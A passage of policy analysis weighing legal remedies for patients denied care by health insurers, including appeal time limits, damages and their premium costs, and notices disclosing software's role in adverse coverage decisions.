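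The requirement to exhaust appeals before suing needs a time limit when a patient cannot wait for care. Congress could let her sue if she has no final decision within 30 days, and could treat repeated denials of the same treatment as one dispute so that an insurer could not restart the process each time she won. But courts would then hear more medical disputes without the agency's record, including some that an appeal would have resolved in the fifth week. Requiring the insurer to keep paying during the appeal would protect patients better. But at $400 a day, 30 days of nursing care would cost the insurer $12,000, which it might never recover if the reviewer found the care unnecessary.

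The remedy should cover the injury, at least when an insurer or developer acted unreasonably. Otherwise the company can ignore most of the harm it causes. Suppose that each year one member in 10,000 wins $500,000. The awards would add $50 to each member's annual premium, and legal costs equal to the awards would raise that to $100. Fewer injuries would offset part of the increase, but some employers might still reduce their health benefits. A cap on damages would make the cost more predictable but would leave the worst-injured patients with the largest uncompensated losses.

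Anyone who receives an adverse decision should learn what part software played in it. The notice could name the system and version, state the system's recommendation, and identify the person who reviewed it. The company would also have to keep the underlying record long enough for a court to examine it. This would have helped the patients the court removed from the Cigna case, and each disclosure would cost little once a company had changed its systems. But disclosure would also prompt some lawsuits over correct decisions, and developers would worry about revealing trade secrets. A notice can also hurt the recipient by starting the time limit for a lawsuit, as Cigna's letter did for Randall Rentsch, so the time limit should not start until the notice explains the decision clearly enough for the recipient to challenge it.
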